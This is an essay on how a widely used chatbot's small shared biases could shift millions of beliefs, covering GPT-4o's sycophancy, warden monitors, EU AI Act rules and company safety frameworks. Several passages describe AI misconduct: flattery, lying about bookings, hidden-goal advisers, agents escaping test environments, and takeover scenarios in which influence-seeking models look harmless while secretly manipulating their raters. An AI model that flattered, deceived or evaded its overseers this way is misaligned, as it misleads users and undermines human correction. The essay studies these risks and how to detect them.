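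The fault in the April 2025 update was obvious within days, so a holdout group would have helped little in finding it, but it would have let OpenAI measure the consequences. Months later, OpenAI could have asked users who got the update and users who didn't about decisions they had made that week and whether they regretted them. Holdout groups would be more useful for a subtle political tilt that appeared in one version and remained in later ones.

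### Later feedback and outside access

OpenAI first explained the GPT-4o fault by saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Asking people for ratings after they know how things turned out would remove the reward for lying about bookings.

Asking users for ratings later would have been less reliable against the flattery in GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues found that most people who acted on a distorted belief expressed no regret, so users might have given the model another good rating. Later ratings also delay training, because the developer must wait weeks for them. Fewer people will answer, and those who do may have received dozens of replies on the same subject, which makes it hard to tell which one helped or harmed them.

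Outside researchers could look for faults that the developer has missed or does not want to find, and they can already do a useful part of this work without private data. OpenAI repeated its simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Qiu and colleagues also studied. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the company used its own recent conversations. An estimate that may be off by a factor of two or three can still reveal a tenfold rise in flattery.

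In April 2025, outsiders could have sent the same messages to the old and new versions of GPT-4o and counted the flattering replies from each. They would have needed early access to the new version more than they needed users' data. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it later acknowledged that it had given too little detail about them in its release notes.

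Public conversations are much less useful for learning how a model affected people's beliefs. Measuring that effect requires linking conversations to later answers or actions, and sharing such records could expose very private information. OpenAI removed identifying information before running its simulation and used only conversations from people who allowed it. A developer could let outside researchers send it survey questions and receive only group averages, but the researchers would have to trust the company to assign the groups and count the answers correctly.

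### Several unlike models

Spreading users across several models would make a shared mistake less likely if the models had different faults. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask how far a developer can achieve this with a single training dataset. They measure the chance that all k models get the same case wrong.

Whether using several models prevents a shared failure depends on where the mistakes come from. Some mistakes result from random choices during training, so a second model trained on the same data may get the case right. With suitable training methods, the chance that all k models fail then shrinks exponentially as k grows. Other mistakes come from the data. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that the models can recognise only from examples. A random sample of 1,000 people contains nobody from the group 37 percent of the time, and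 any number of models trained on such a sample would all fail the group. If three models each had their own random sample of 1,000, all three would lack examples only 5 percent of the time.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, only more data can solve this problem. To reduce the chance of a joint failure to γ, the developer may need to enlarge the sample by a factor that grows with log(1/γ). Dividing a fixed amount of data among several models gives each model less to learn from.

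That result concerns programs that sort cases into two classes, so it does not transfer directly to chatbots. But a fault learned from people's approval may be even harder to remove by adding data. If raters generally prefer flattery, a developer who collects ten times as many ratings from similar people will measure that preference more accurately. To get a model with a different fault, the developer would need raters with different preferences or a reward that doesn't depend on approval.

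Access to a second company's model would have helped more in some known cases than in others. The GPT-4o of April 2025 flattered people unusually strongly, so another company's model would probably have given many of them a more sober answer. In the Dutch election test, though, more than one of the four chatbots probably tilted towards the same two parties. In the book experiment, the five companies' models were about equally persuasive when instructed to promote sponsored books. Building more models would also be expensive, and users would have to decide what to believe when the answers conflict.

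### Warnings during a conversation

General warnings are easy to give, but their results are mixed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used their simulated medical task again and found that telling people the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80 percent of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, but in a further experiment, people who got AI advice with a warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI. In the book experiment, a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book only from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

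A warning may work better if it refers to what the chatbot has just written. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a second model, the warden, that reads the conversation and privately advises the user when it detects manipulation, but cannot block or change anything. The 120 participants each made four decisions, such as whom to hire or how to invest, after talking to an AI adviser. In two of these, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee.

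Participants made the decision that the manipulative adviser promoted 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. The warden was an older and weaker model than the adviser, which is encouraging because a protective model may not always be as capable as the one it monitors. The 19-point reduction in the hiring task, however, could be due to chance.

The warden also made people distrust honest advisers, whose success fell by 8.6 points. Whether that price is worth paying depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative. In 100,000 conversations, the warden would prevent about 35 bad decisions and spoil about 8,600 good ones. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the warden does more good than harm only when about a fifth of conversations are manipulative:

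8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 35.0) ≈ 0.20

This calculation is probably too harsh. When the warden led participants to refuse an honest request for access to a folder, the participants usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading a single file. In another task, it steered people who had an honest adviser towards the better choice. A developer could also use wardens only in conversations where manipulation is likely or especially harmful, such as those with a chatbot that earns money from sales. The extra model still adds to the cost of every conversation it monitors, and a company that runs it can read whatever users confide.

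Nobody knows whether a warden would have helped people who talked to the flattering GPT-4o. The advisers in the experiment tried to steer participants towards a choice somebody else had picked, whereas GPT-4o encouraged people in what they already wanted. Many users might have ignored a warning they didn't want to hear.

A widely used warden would also have the same habits in every conversation. In the investment task, the warden sometimes treated an honest adviser's preference for the highest average return as a sign of manipulation, and it reinforced some participants' wish to avoid the worst outcome. If hundreds of millions of people used that warden, it could make them all overly cautious in the same way.

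## Do laws and company rules treat this as a systemic risk?

An update that moved every ChatGPT user's opinion of a policy by a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale could turn millions of opponents into supporters. Only the developer could easily measure such a shift, so it matters whether any rule requires the developer to check for one. Existing rules treat manipulation as harm to the person manipulated, as deliberate misuse, or, more rarely, as a risk that grows with the number of users. A quarter-point shift does little harm to any one person and can happen without anyone intending it, so only rules of the third kind fit it well.

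### Reach in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if they appreciably impair people's ability to decide and are likely to cause significant harm. This ban deals with harm to particular people. A chatbot that talked patients out of necessary medicine might break it, but a quarter-point shift would not appreciably impair anyone's decisions.

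The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models (those usable for many different tasks) that present systemic risk. It defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to, for example, health, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

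Reach matters more in the recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles. Under recital 111, a model should count as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the market. Under an annex, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must consider the number of registered users. A model is presumed to have a high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

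Under these passages, a model's reach can help bring it under the Act, but the developer has to assess a risk only if it meets the definition, which still requires a link to high-impact capabilities. A slight political tilt has no obvious link to them, since a mediocre model can have the same tilt. The developer of a regulated model might therefore not have to assess this risk.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue for taking reach more seriously. They write that a chatbot that presents facts selectively could gradually change each user's beliefs a little, and that these changes add up when millions of people use the same model. One of their examples is a model that tends to argue against AI regulation whenever someone raises the subject. They expect such risks to be less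 severe than those from dangerous capabilities, because reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think the harm is almost certainly happening already.

Röttger and colleagues propose that companies report each month how many people use each model, so that the regulator can add up the totals. This would show how many people a biased model could influence, but not whether it was biased or had changed anyone's mind. They acknowledge that counting users could burden more companies, draw attention away from the most dangerous models, strain the regulator's staff and start political arguments over what counts as bias.

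In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed safety rules urge the Commission to apply the systemic-risk duties only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. They drafted the rules assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them.

### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out those rules in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Code is voluntary, and a company may comply with the EU AI Act in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

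Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model enables "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether the targets are whole populations or people who make important decisions. The means include persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly in long exchanges and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence.

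This is one of the few rules that address scale directly, since it mentions large populations. But "strategic" and "targeting" suggest a deliberate plan, such as a government using a chatbot to spread propaganda. The words fit less well when a model's bias arose by accident in training.

A regulator could read the definition more broadly. Under the Code's glossary, deception includes any model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, whether or not anyone planned it. Signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose. A developer whose model lied to every customer about failed bookings would therefore find it hard to argue that the Code didn't apply. It would be easier to argue that the Code doesn't cover a quarter-point shift produced by true but one-sided remarks.

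The Code also requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies, which could include correlated manipulation. The examples they must consider include risks to democratic processes and public mental health, and the Code lists the number of end users as a possible source of risk. But each additional risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the developer is the first to judge whether it is.

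Even a developer who accepted that the tilt was a systemic risk could complete the main steps without measuring it:

| Step | What the Code requires | How a quarter-point shift could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | State-of-the-art tests of the model's capabilities, tendencies or effects | The developer could test what the model writes without testing what readers believe |
| Risk estimate | The probability and severity of harm, in numbers or words | A rating such as "moderate" is enough |
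| Limits on acceptable risk | Measurable levels defined by the model's capabilities | A tilt can appear without any new capability |
| Monitoring after release | Information on capabilities, tendencies or effects, for example from user feedback | Users don't notice the shift, or like the replies that cause it |
| Incident reports | Reports of deaths, serious harm to health, cyber breaches and similar events | No single event occurs |

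Under the Code, the models that most people use could be exempt from outside evaluation. Signatories don't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher on tests of relevant capabilities, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The conditions don't mention the number of users. Suppose GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI assigned to its free plan, scored lower than GPT-6 Sol, which paying customers get. OpenAI might then argue that Luna needed no outside evaluation for manipulation, although Luna probably has many times as many users. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, could reply that having many more users materially raises the risk, which would rule out the exemption.

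The Code's requirement for state-of-the-art tests could eventually close some of these gaps. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond ordinary good practice. If comparisons with holdout groups became an established way to detect manipulation, a developer who tested only the model's replies would find it harder to claim to meet that standard. The Code currently allows these comparisons but does not clearly require them.

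### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test general-purpose models itself, order corrections and impose fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission named harmful manipulation among the large-scale harms that developers of the most advanced models must address.

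The first formal requests for information followed within the month. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers that deal with the office, dates them to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. On September 1 the Commission said it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Mondaq describes one set of questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another about copyright and training data.

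The monitoring questions come closest to the problem of a small shift. A full answer would show whether a developer studies how its model affects users' beliefs or only what the model writes. The Commission was still analysing the replies in November, when Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, discussed them with reporters. It had already sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on November 6, this time about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports.

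In December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies over those escapes, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Fines under the Act can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales, which gives developers a serious reason to cooperate. But none of these reported steps was specifically about manipulation.

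Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had learned of some escapes through the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. People whose opinions have moved by a quarter of a point, unlike a company that has been hacked, have no damage they can discover and report. Mätzler mentions that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, but an employee could report such a shift only if someone at the company had measured it.

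### What three developers have promised

Companies also write rules for themselves. These rules state what a company intends, and the company can usually change them when it likes.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model's abilities could lead to severe harm unless the company adds protections. In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and this misuse could reasonably be expected to cause harm on a severe scale. The framework therefore treats manipulation mainly as misuse. This suits experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues, in which the model manipulated people because the researchers had told it to. But a model that shifts each user's beliefs or behaviour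 only slightly, without anyone instructing it to, could stay far below this level while reaching a billion people.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers the most severe risks from its models, originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025. The revised framework prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, beyond what was already possible, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through other measures, such as investigating influence operations and restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying.

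A reasonable argument for this choice is that a framework for catastrophes works better if it covers few dangers, and that a gradual change of opinion leaves time to respond. But people can respond only if they notice the change, which is doubtful if nobody measures it. The other methods are also aimed largely at customers who misuse the model, and a slight bias in the model's answers can arise without any misuse.

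OpenAI began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o nine days after it published the revision. Keeping persuasion on the list would probably not have prevented this, because the earlier framework covered how persuasive a model could be, and the problem with GPT-4o was that it agreed with people too readily. Despite the revision, OpenAI's European commitments still require it, as a signatory of the Code, to assess harmful manipulation, wherever it documents the work.

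OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, comes closer to addressing the fault in GPT-4o. Its 2025 versions prohibit the model from flattering users or steering them in pursuit of its own agenda, and they forbid using OpenAI's models for manipulation at scale. These rules cover individual conversations and deliberate campaigns, but a model can appear to follow them in any single conversation and still favour one side slightly across millions.

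Of the company documents, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* addresses reach most directly. It describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have and is central to their training. It warns that, because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It also treats Claude's replies as more like policies than individual choices, since many people with different aims send similar messages. This idea mainly helps Claude decide whether to answer a risky request, but it applies equally well to a small bias, which matters only because the model repeats it.

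These passages guide the model's behaviour but don't oblige Anthropic to run a study. They also may not prevent the problem, because a model can try to avoid pushing its opinions and still present one side more favourably through a habit undetected by both the model and the people who trained it. The constitution could itself be a source of such a habit, since Anthropic uses the same text to shape every copy. The company acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not match the document and promises to report such failures, for example in the system cards it publishes about its models, but it can report only the failures it finds.

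### Evidence that companies comply

The published evidence shows that all three developers study influence on users, but their methods could miss a small shift in beliefs. DeepMind tested models with a goal to pursue, Anthropic searched ordinary conversations for signs of distorted judgment, and OpenAI replays old conversations with new models. None of these studies randomly assigned ordinary users to two versions of a model and compared their beliefs afterwards.

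Outsiders can't easily tell what else the companies do. According to the European Commission, developers send their safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports to the AI Office through a confidential platform. The Code requires them to publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. If a summary doesn't mention a shift in users' opinions, the developer may have found none or may not have checked.

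Signatories to the Code must offer enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, must not retaliate against them, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators could use this access to find a bias in a model's replies, but they still couldn't measure its effect on the beliefs of the model's actual users.

The AI Office could try to obtain that evidence without a new law. The Act allows the Commission to demand information it needs to check whether a developer is meeting its duties. The office could ask for the results of user trials, like the one OpenAI ran before releasing the flattering GPT-4o, and ask whether any included questions about what users believed. Forcing a developer to add those questions would be harder, because the developer could object that a small, unintended shift in users' beliefs is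 not a systemic risk under the Act. There are also good reasons to be wary of a government that tells companies which political opinions to measure, so independent researchers could choose the questions instead.

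## Is misleading millions of judges as dangerous as tampering with the world?

In the booking example, the airline's passenger list was still correct, so the traveller could have learned the truth by phoning the airline. If the assistant had forged an entry in the list, the airline would have given her the same wrong answer. People usually regard misleading a judge as a milder failure than world tampering because a false belief doesn't change the facts, and anyone who looks again can find them.

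But some facts depend on what people judge. An election result is the sum of voters' choices, so a model that changes enough votes changes the result, and a recount would confirm the new result. Buyers decide which products survive, officials decide whether a company may sell a medicine, and patients decide whether to take it. A developer's raters decide which replies training reinforces, so misleading them changes the next model.

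*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) applies this argument to a single user. A system that can only talk gains power over events as its user stops questioning its answers, and those answers affect how quickly that happens. A test before release may show that no single answer can do much harm, but the user may trust the system far more a year later.

However, some outcomes don't depend on anyone's judgment. If officials are misled into approving a medicine that damages the liver, it can harm the patients who take it, whatever anyone believes about its safety.

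### Limits, speed, visibility, reversal and correction

Tampering with the world requires access to whatever is being changed. A chatbot that can only write text can't alter a passenger list, and a model that has broken into one airline's system must still break into the next. Misleading people requires only a conversation, though their knowledge, their attention and the other sources they consult limit it. AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, can combine the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that an agent trying to manipulate somebody could order them presents or blackmail them.

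Tampering usually does damage faster than misleading people does. An attack on a power grid can cause harm within minutes, whereas opinions tend to shift over weeks or months. But false beliefs can also cause harm quickly when people respond to one another. If a widely used chatbot told depositors that a sound bank was about to fail, they could withdraw their money within hours and cause it to fail.

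A forged entry in a passenger list often leaves a discrepancy, such as a seat that nobody paid for. Sometimes an intruder hides the tampering, for instance by making a sensor report normal readings. When voters are misled, no record shows a discrepancy, because the ballots match what the voters wanted that day. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) adds that because conversations with an AI are private, people have no shared place to contest a bias in them.

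How far the damage can be reversed depends more on the outcome than on the method. An airline can restore an altered passenger list from a backup, but nobody can undo a death. Similarly, misled people can change their minds and a parliament can repeal a tax, but nobody can undo a war that voters supported because of a false claim. Timing also matters, and *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that early intervention may reverse the harm from an AI's hidden influence on people's ideas.

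The greatest difference may be in how each affects people's ability to correct the damage. People who discover a forged passenger list want to repair it and know roughly how. If a model has misled the people responsible for repairs, they may see nothing to repair. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe government as a loop in which citizens send demands to institutions, institutions turn them into decisions, and citizens judge the results and respond. A shared bias in citizens' judgment affects this loop twice, when they vote and when they assess the results. But extreme tampering can prevent correction even more thoroughly. Someone who controls the army or the communications network can stop people from acting on the truth even if everyone knows it.

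### From a slight tilt to a referendum result

Suppose a country holds a referendum on a new tax, and a widely used assistant presents the tax slightly more favourably than the evidence warrants. Five percent of voters discuss it with the assistant, and on polling day their opinions are still 1.9 points more favourable on a 100-point scale, the shift Hackenburg and colleagues measured five to ten months after their experiments.

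If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points and centre on the line between support and opposition, about 3 percent of these people will have changed sides, or 0.15 percent of all voters. Each of them takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the gap moves by 0.3 percentage points. That is enough to pass a tax that would otherwise have lost by 49.9 to 50.1 percent.

Most referendums are not that close. To overturn a defeat by 5 percentage points, the assistant would have to move half of all voters by about 3 points. The evidence also varies greatly from one step to the next:

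| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model favours one side with every user | Documented for GPT-4o on feminism and for chatbots in the Dutch election test |
| Many voters ask it about the subject | Nobody has measured how many ask, or how many follow the advice |
| Their opinions move the same way | Strong for models told to persuade, thin for models with no such instruction |
| The shift lasts until polling day | A small part lasted in one follow-up, but the experiments included no opposing campaign |
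| Changed opinions become changed votes | No direct evidence, and in one study effects on attitudes did not predict effects on behaviour |
| The votes cross the threshold | Arithmetic, if the earlier steps hold |
| The government carries out the decision | Follows from ordinary law, with or without AI |

The step from opinions to votes is the weakest. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, judged that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election outcomes so far, though this could change as AI improves. An assistant's tilt differs from such a campaign because people chose to ask the assistant. Its effect would also be very hard to detect in an election result. Opinion polls often miss by several points, so an effect of 0.3 points could decide a close vote without anyone being able to show it.

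A regulator's decision can depend on far fewer people. If a panel would have rejected a medicine by six votes to five, changing one member's mind gets it approved. A mistaken approval is more likely to be discovered than a mistaken vote on a tax, since doctors will eventually see patients with damaged livers, whereas nobody can observe how the country would have fared without the tax.

An assistant can also distort an official decision without changing anyone's mind. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine an agency that invites comments on a proposed rule and checks every writer's identity. Officials tend to read a well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knows and cares about the subject. Once assistants write most of the letters, a well-argued letter is no longer a sign of either, and officials may misread what the public wants even though no letter is fraudulent. If most writers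 use the same assistant, a bias in its arguments could also look like broad public agreement.

### Christiano's two kinds of failure

*What failure looks like* (2019), an influential essay by the researcher Paul Christiano, describes how such distortions could accumulate. In his example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because trial and error requires a quick measure of success and there isn't one. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between our ability to persuade people and our ability to help them find out what is true.

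The same gap appears wherever an institution pursues a measurable substitute for what people want. A police force judged on complaints and on how safe people feel can score well by reducing crime, but also by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. A company judged on profit can make money by serving its customers or by manipulating them. These examples combine evaluator manipulation with world tampering. Police who hide a crime report, for instance, falsify the record, which makes citizens feel safe.

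At first people notice such problems and choose better measures. Christiano worries that society will become too complicated for people to repair by unaided reasoning. They would then have to use the same kind of optimisation, which would again pursue something easy to measure. Educated people may sincerely disagree about whether anything is wrong, since they are getting richer. People may never all agree that society has lost control.

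The second kind of failure is sudden. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence. While people are in charge, such a system can best gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. Later, a war or a serious cyberattack might cause some automated systems to fail. This would put others into unfamiliar conditions, until failures spread faster than people could recover. At that point, influence-seeking systems would have little reason to keep cooperating. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may not get a medium-sized one as a warning.

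In this account, misleading people comes before action, though Christiano also allows for a transfer of power by legal or deceptive means without visible destruction. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he said people might be unable to reverse such a transfer if they had delegated most work to billions of AI systems, because nearly everything would then be done by AIs that didn't want the change undone.

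Christiano supports these scenarios with reasoning about incentives and acknowledges that any precise picture of catastrophe is unlikely to come true. There is some evidence for the scenarios' first step from experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which models learned to please simulated users at the users' expense. There is no comparable evidence for the later steps.

### Would the AI systems fail together?

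Since 2020, alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have debated how similar advanced systems will be to one another. The argument that they will be very similar is largely economic. Training a leading model costs far more than running another copy, so most organisations will use an existing model instead of training their own. Rivals will copy methods that have worked, because a failed training run is expensive, and developers will use each model to help build the next.

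If the models are that alike, they will probably either all be trustworthy or all be untrustworthy, so people couldn't rely on honest models to expose dishonest ones. Models that were hiding their aims might also coordinate easily, and could wait until they were able to act all at once, so no early failure would warn people.

Critics reply that companies adapt models to different tasks with different data, which could give the models different faults. Similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation either, since humans are very alike and still fight. And a group of models is unlikely to go straight from being unable to deceive anyone to deceiving everyone flawlessly, so somebody would probably catch a clumsy attempt first.

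These objections are stronger against a coordinated seizure of power than against a shared habit. Similar training is enough to make models flatter users or favour the same tax, even if they don't coordinate or have any information about one another.

### Losing control without an attack

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a wider danger, in which AI gradually replaces people in the economy, culture and government. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) quotes their description of the result, in which humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

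This could happen even if AI never misled anyone. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that governments have to listen to citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work and participation. That dependence would weaken if AI did the work, and voters might then know exactly what was wrong but have little power to change it.

Distorted judgment could speed the process up. Sharma and colleagues expect people working alone to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI directly. If the assistants distorted a team's values but also made it more efficient, the team would still win. A growing share of important work would then reflect values that people wouldn't have chosen. Sharma and colleagues stress that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is more permanent and pervasive than anything they observed in conversations.

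*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice such small losses of control until they had already given up authority. It lists questions that Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to answer, including how to tell whether AI is helping people or displacing them, where the tipping points lie and which remedies work. Until these questions are answered, nobody can tell how close a society is to losing control.

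*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because building AI takes investment, electricity and chips, and a society whose economy and politics were breaking down might be unable to supply them.

Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, a paper by 30 authors, focus on humanity's shared capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. They describe three ways in which AI could damage it:

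- AI can persuade and manipulate people, whether somebody misuses it or the harm is unintended, as with sycophancy.
- People can hand their thinking over to AI and become worse at it.
- People and AI systems can learn from one another in loops that narrow the range of ideas.

Yang and colleagues expect these effects to reinforce one another. For example, someone who has stopped checking arguments is easier to persuade, and a later model may learn from what that person writes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) provides evidence for the second effect from randomised trials, in which people who had used AI gave up more readily and did worse on their own afterwards. This can happen even when the AI is honest, as in the economic model of knowledge collapse.

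Yang and colleagues argue that humanity's ability to handle any serious danger may depend on how well its institutions can still reason. On this view, misleading millions of people is dangerous partly because it leaves them less able to deal with an epidemic, a war or an AI system that acts against them. They also argue that AI could improve collective reasoning more than any earlier tool, but that this won't happen by default.

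### The case that action is the graver danger

A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital endangers its patients whatever they or their doctors believe. Bales cites the WannaCry attack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and warns that AI could make such attacks larger and more frequent. AI could also help small groups make biological weapons. A released pathogen can kill people whatever they believe, and correcting the public record afterwards doesn't undo the deaths.

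A system that controls physical force may also not need to persuade anyone. If an AI commanded a country's drones and police, citizens who saw through every lie would still have to obey. A misled population that still controls its institutions can at least recover when it learns the truth.

People who fear an AI takeover often treat manipulation as a step towards it. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* imagines a model called Alex that understands how people train it. While humans are in control, Alex earns the most reward by appearing safe and secretly manipulating them in some cases. To do this, it only has to fool the few people who rate its behaviour, not millions of users, so the size of the audience matters much less than what the model can do once those people trust it.

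Documented cases also support the view that tampering is more dangerous. The AI agents that escaped from test environments in 2026 entered other companies' systems, whereas nobody has shown that a chatbot decided an election. But the comparison is skewed, because intrusions are much easier to detect than manipulation.

The two dangers also depend on each other. Almost nobody with power wants an AI takeover, so a takeover would probably require influential people to underestimate the risk. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* argues that there are very solid grounds for thinking that AI's influence on how people form beliefs is important. If officials and company directors relied on a model that made AI systems like itself look safer than they were, their misplaced confidence could allow AI to cause physical harm. Bales likewise warns that AI's various harms could worsen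 one another and that the combination might cause a catastrophe.

### The case that shared deception stays bounded

A deception that reaches everyone also gives many people a reason to expose it. A rival company can win customers by showing that the leading assistant favours one side. Opponents of the tax, who lost by a fraction of a point, have a strong reason to test how the assistant answered questions about it. Courts, parliaments and scientific journals already assume that people are biased, and set opponents against each other so that one side looks for what the other missed.

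This works even if both sides use the same assistant, as long as each asks it for arguments against the other. It works less well if rival models share a fault, or if opponents never see the conversations where it appears.

Institutions also have limited time. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local offices with requests for public records. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount that officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, had to divert many staff from running elections to finding documents. The activists did this without advanced AI, which could let one person produce thousands of plausible requests or complaints. Staff would have to read them all, leaving less time to find the real errors they might otherwise have caught.

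AI may also strengthen the checks. *AI for epistemics* describes tools that would trace where a claim came from, show what evidence it depends on and gather the best arguments for and against it. People who reasoned better with these tools could then build and choose better ones, which might improve their reasoning further. The same piece suggests that the hardest part may be getting people to want accurate answers.

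Facts also limit a shared deception. A company that believes a weak bridge is strong will learn otherwise when it cracks, and a finance ministry will notice if a tax brings in half of what it expected. But people still have to explain even an obvious failure. If the tax raises too little, some people will blame its design, others will blame evasion, and many may ask the assistant who is right.
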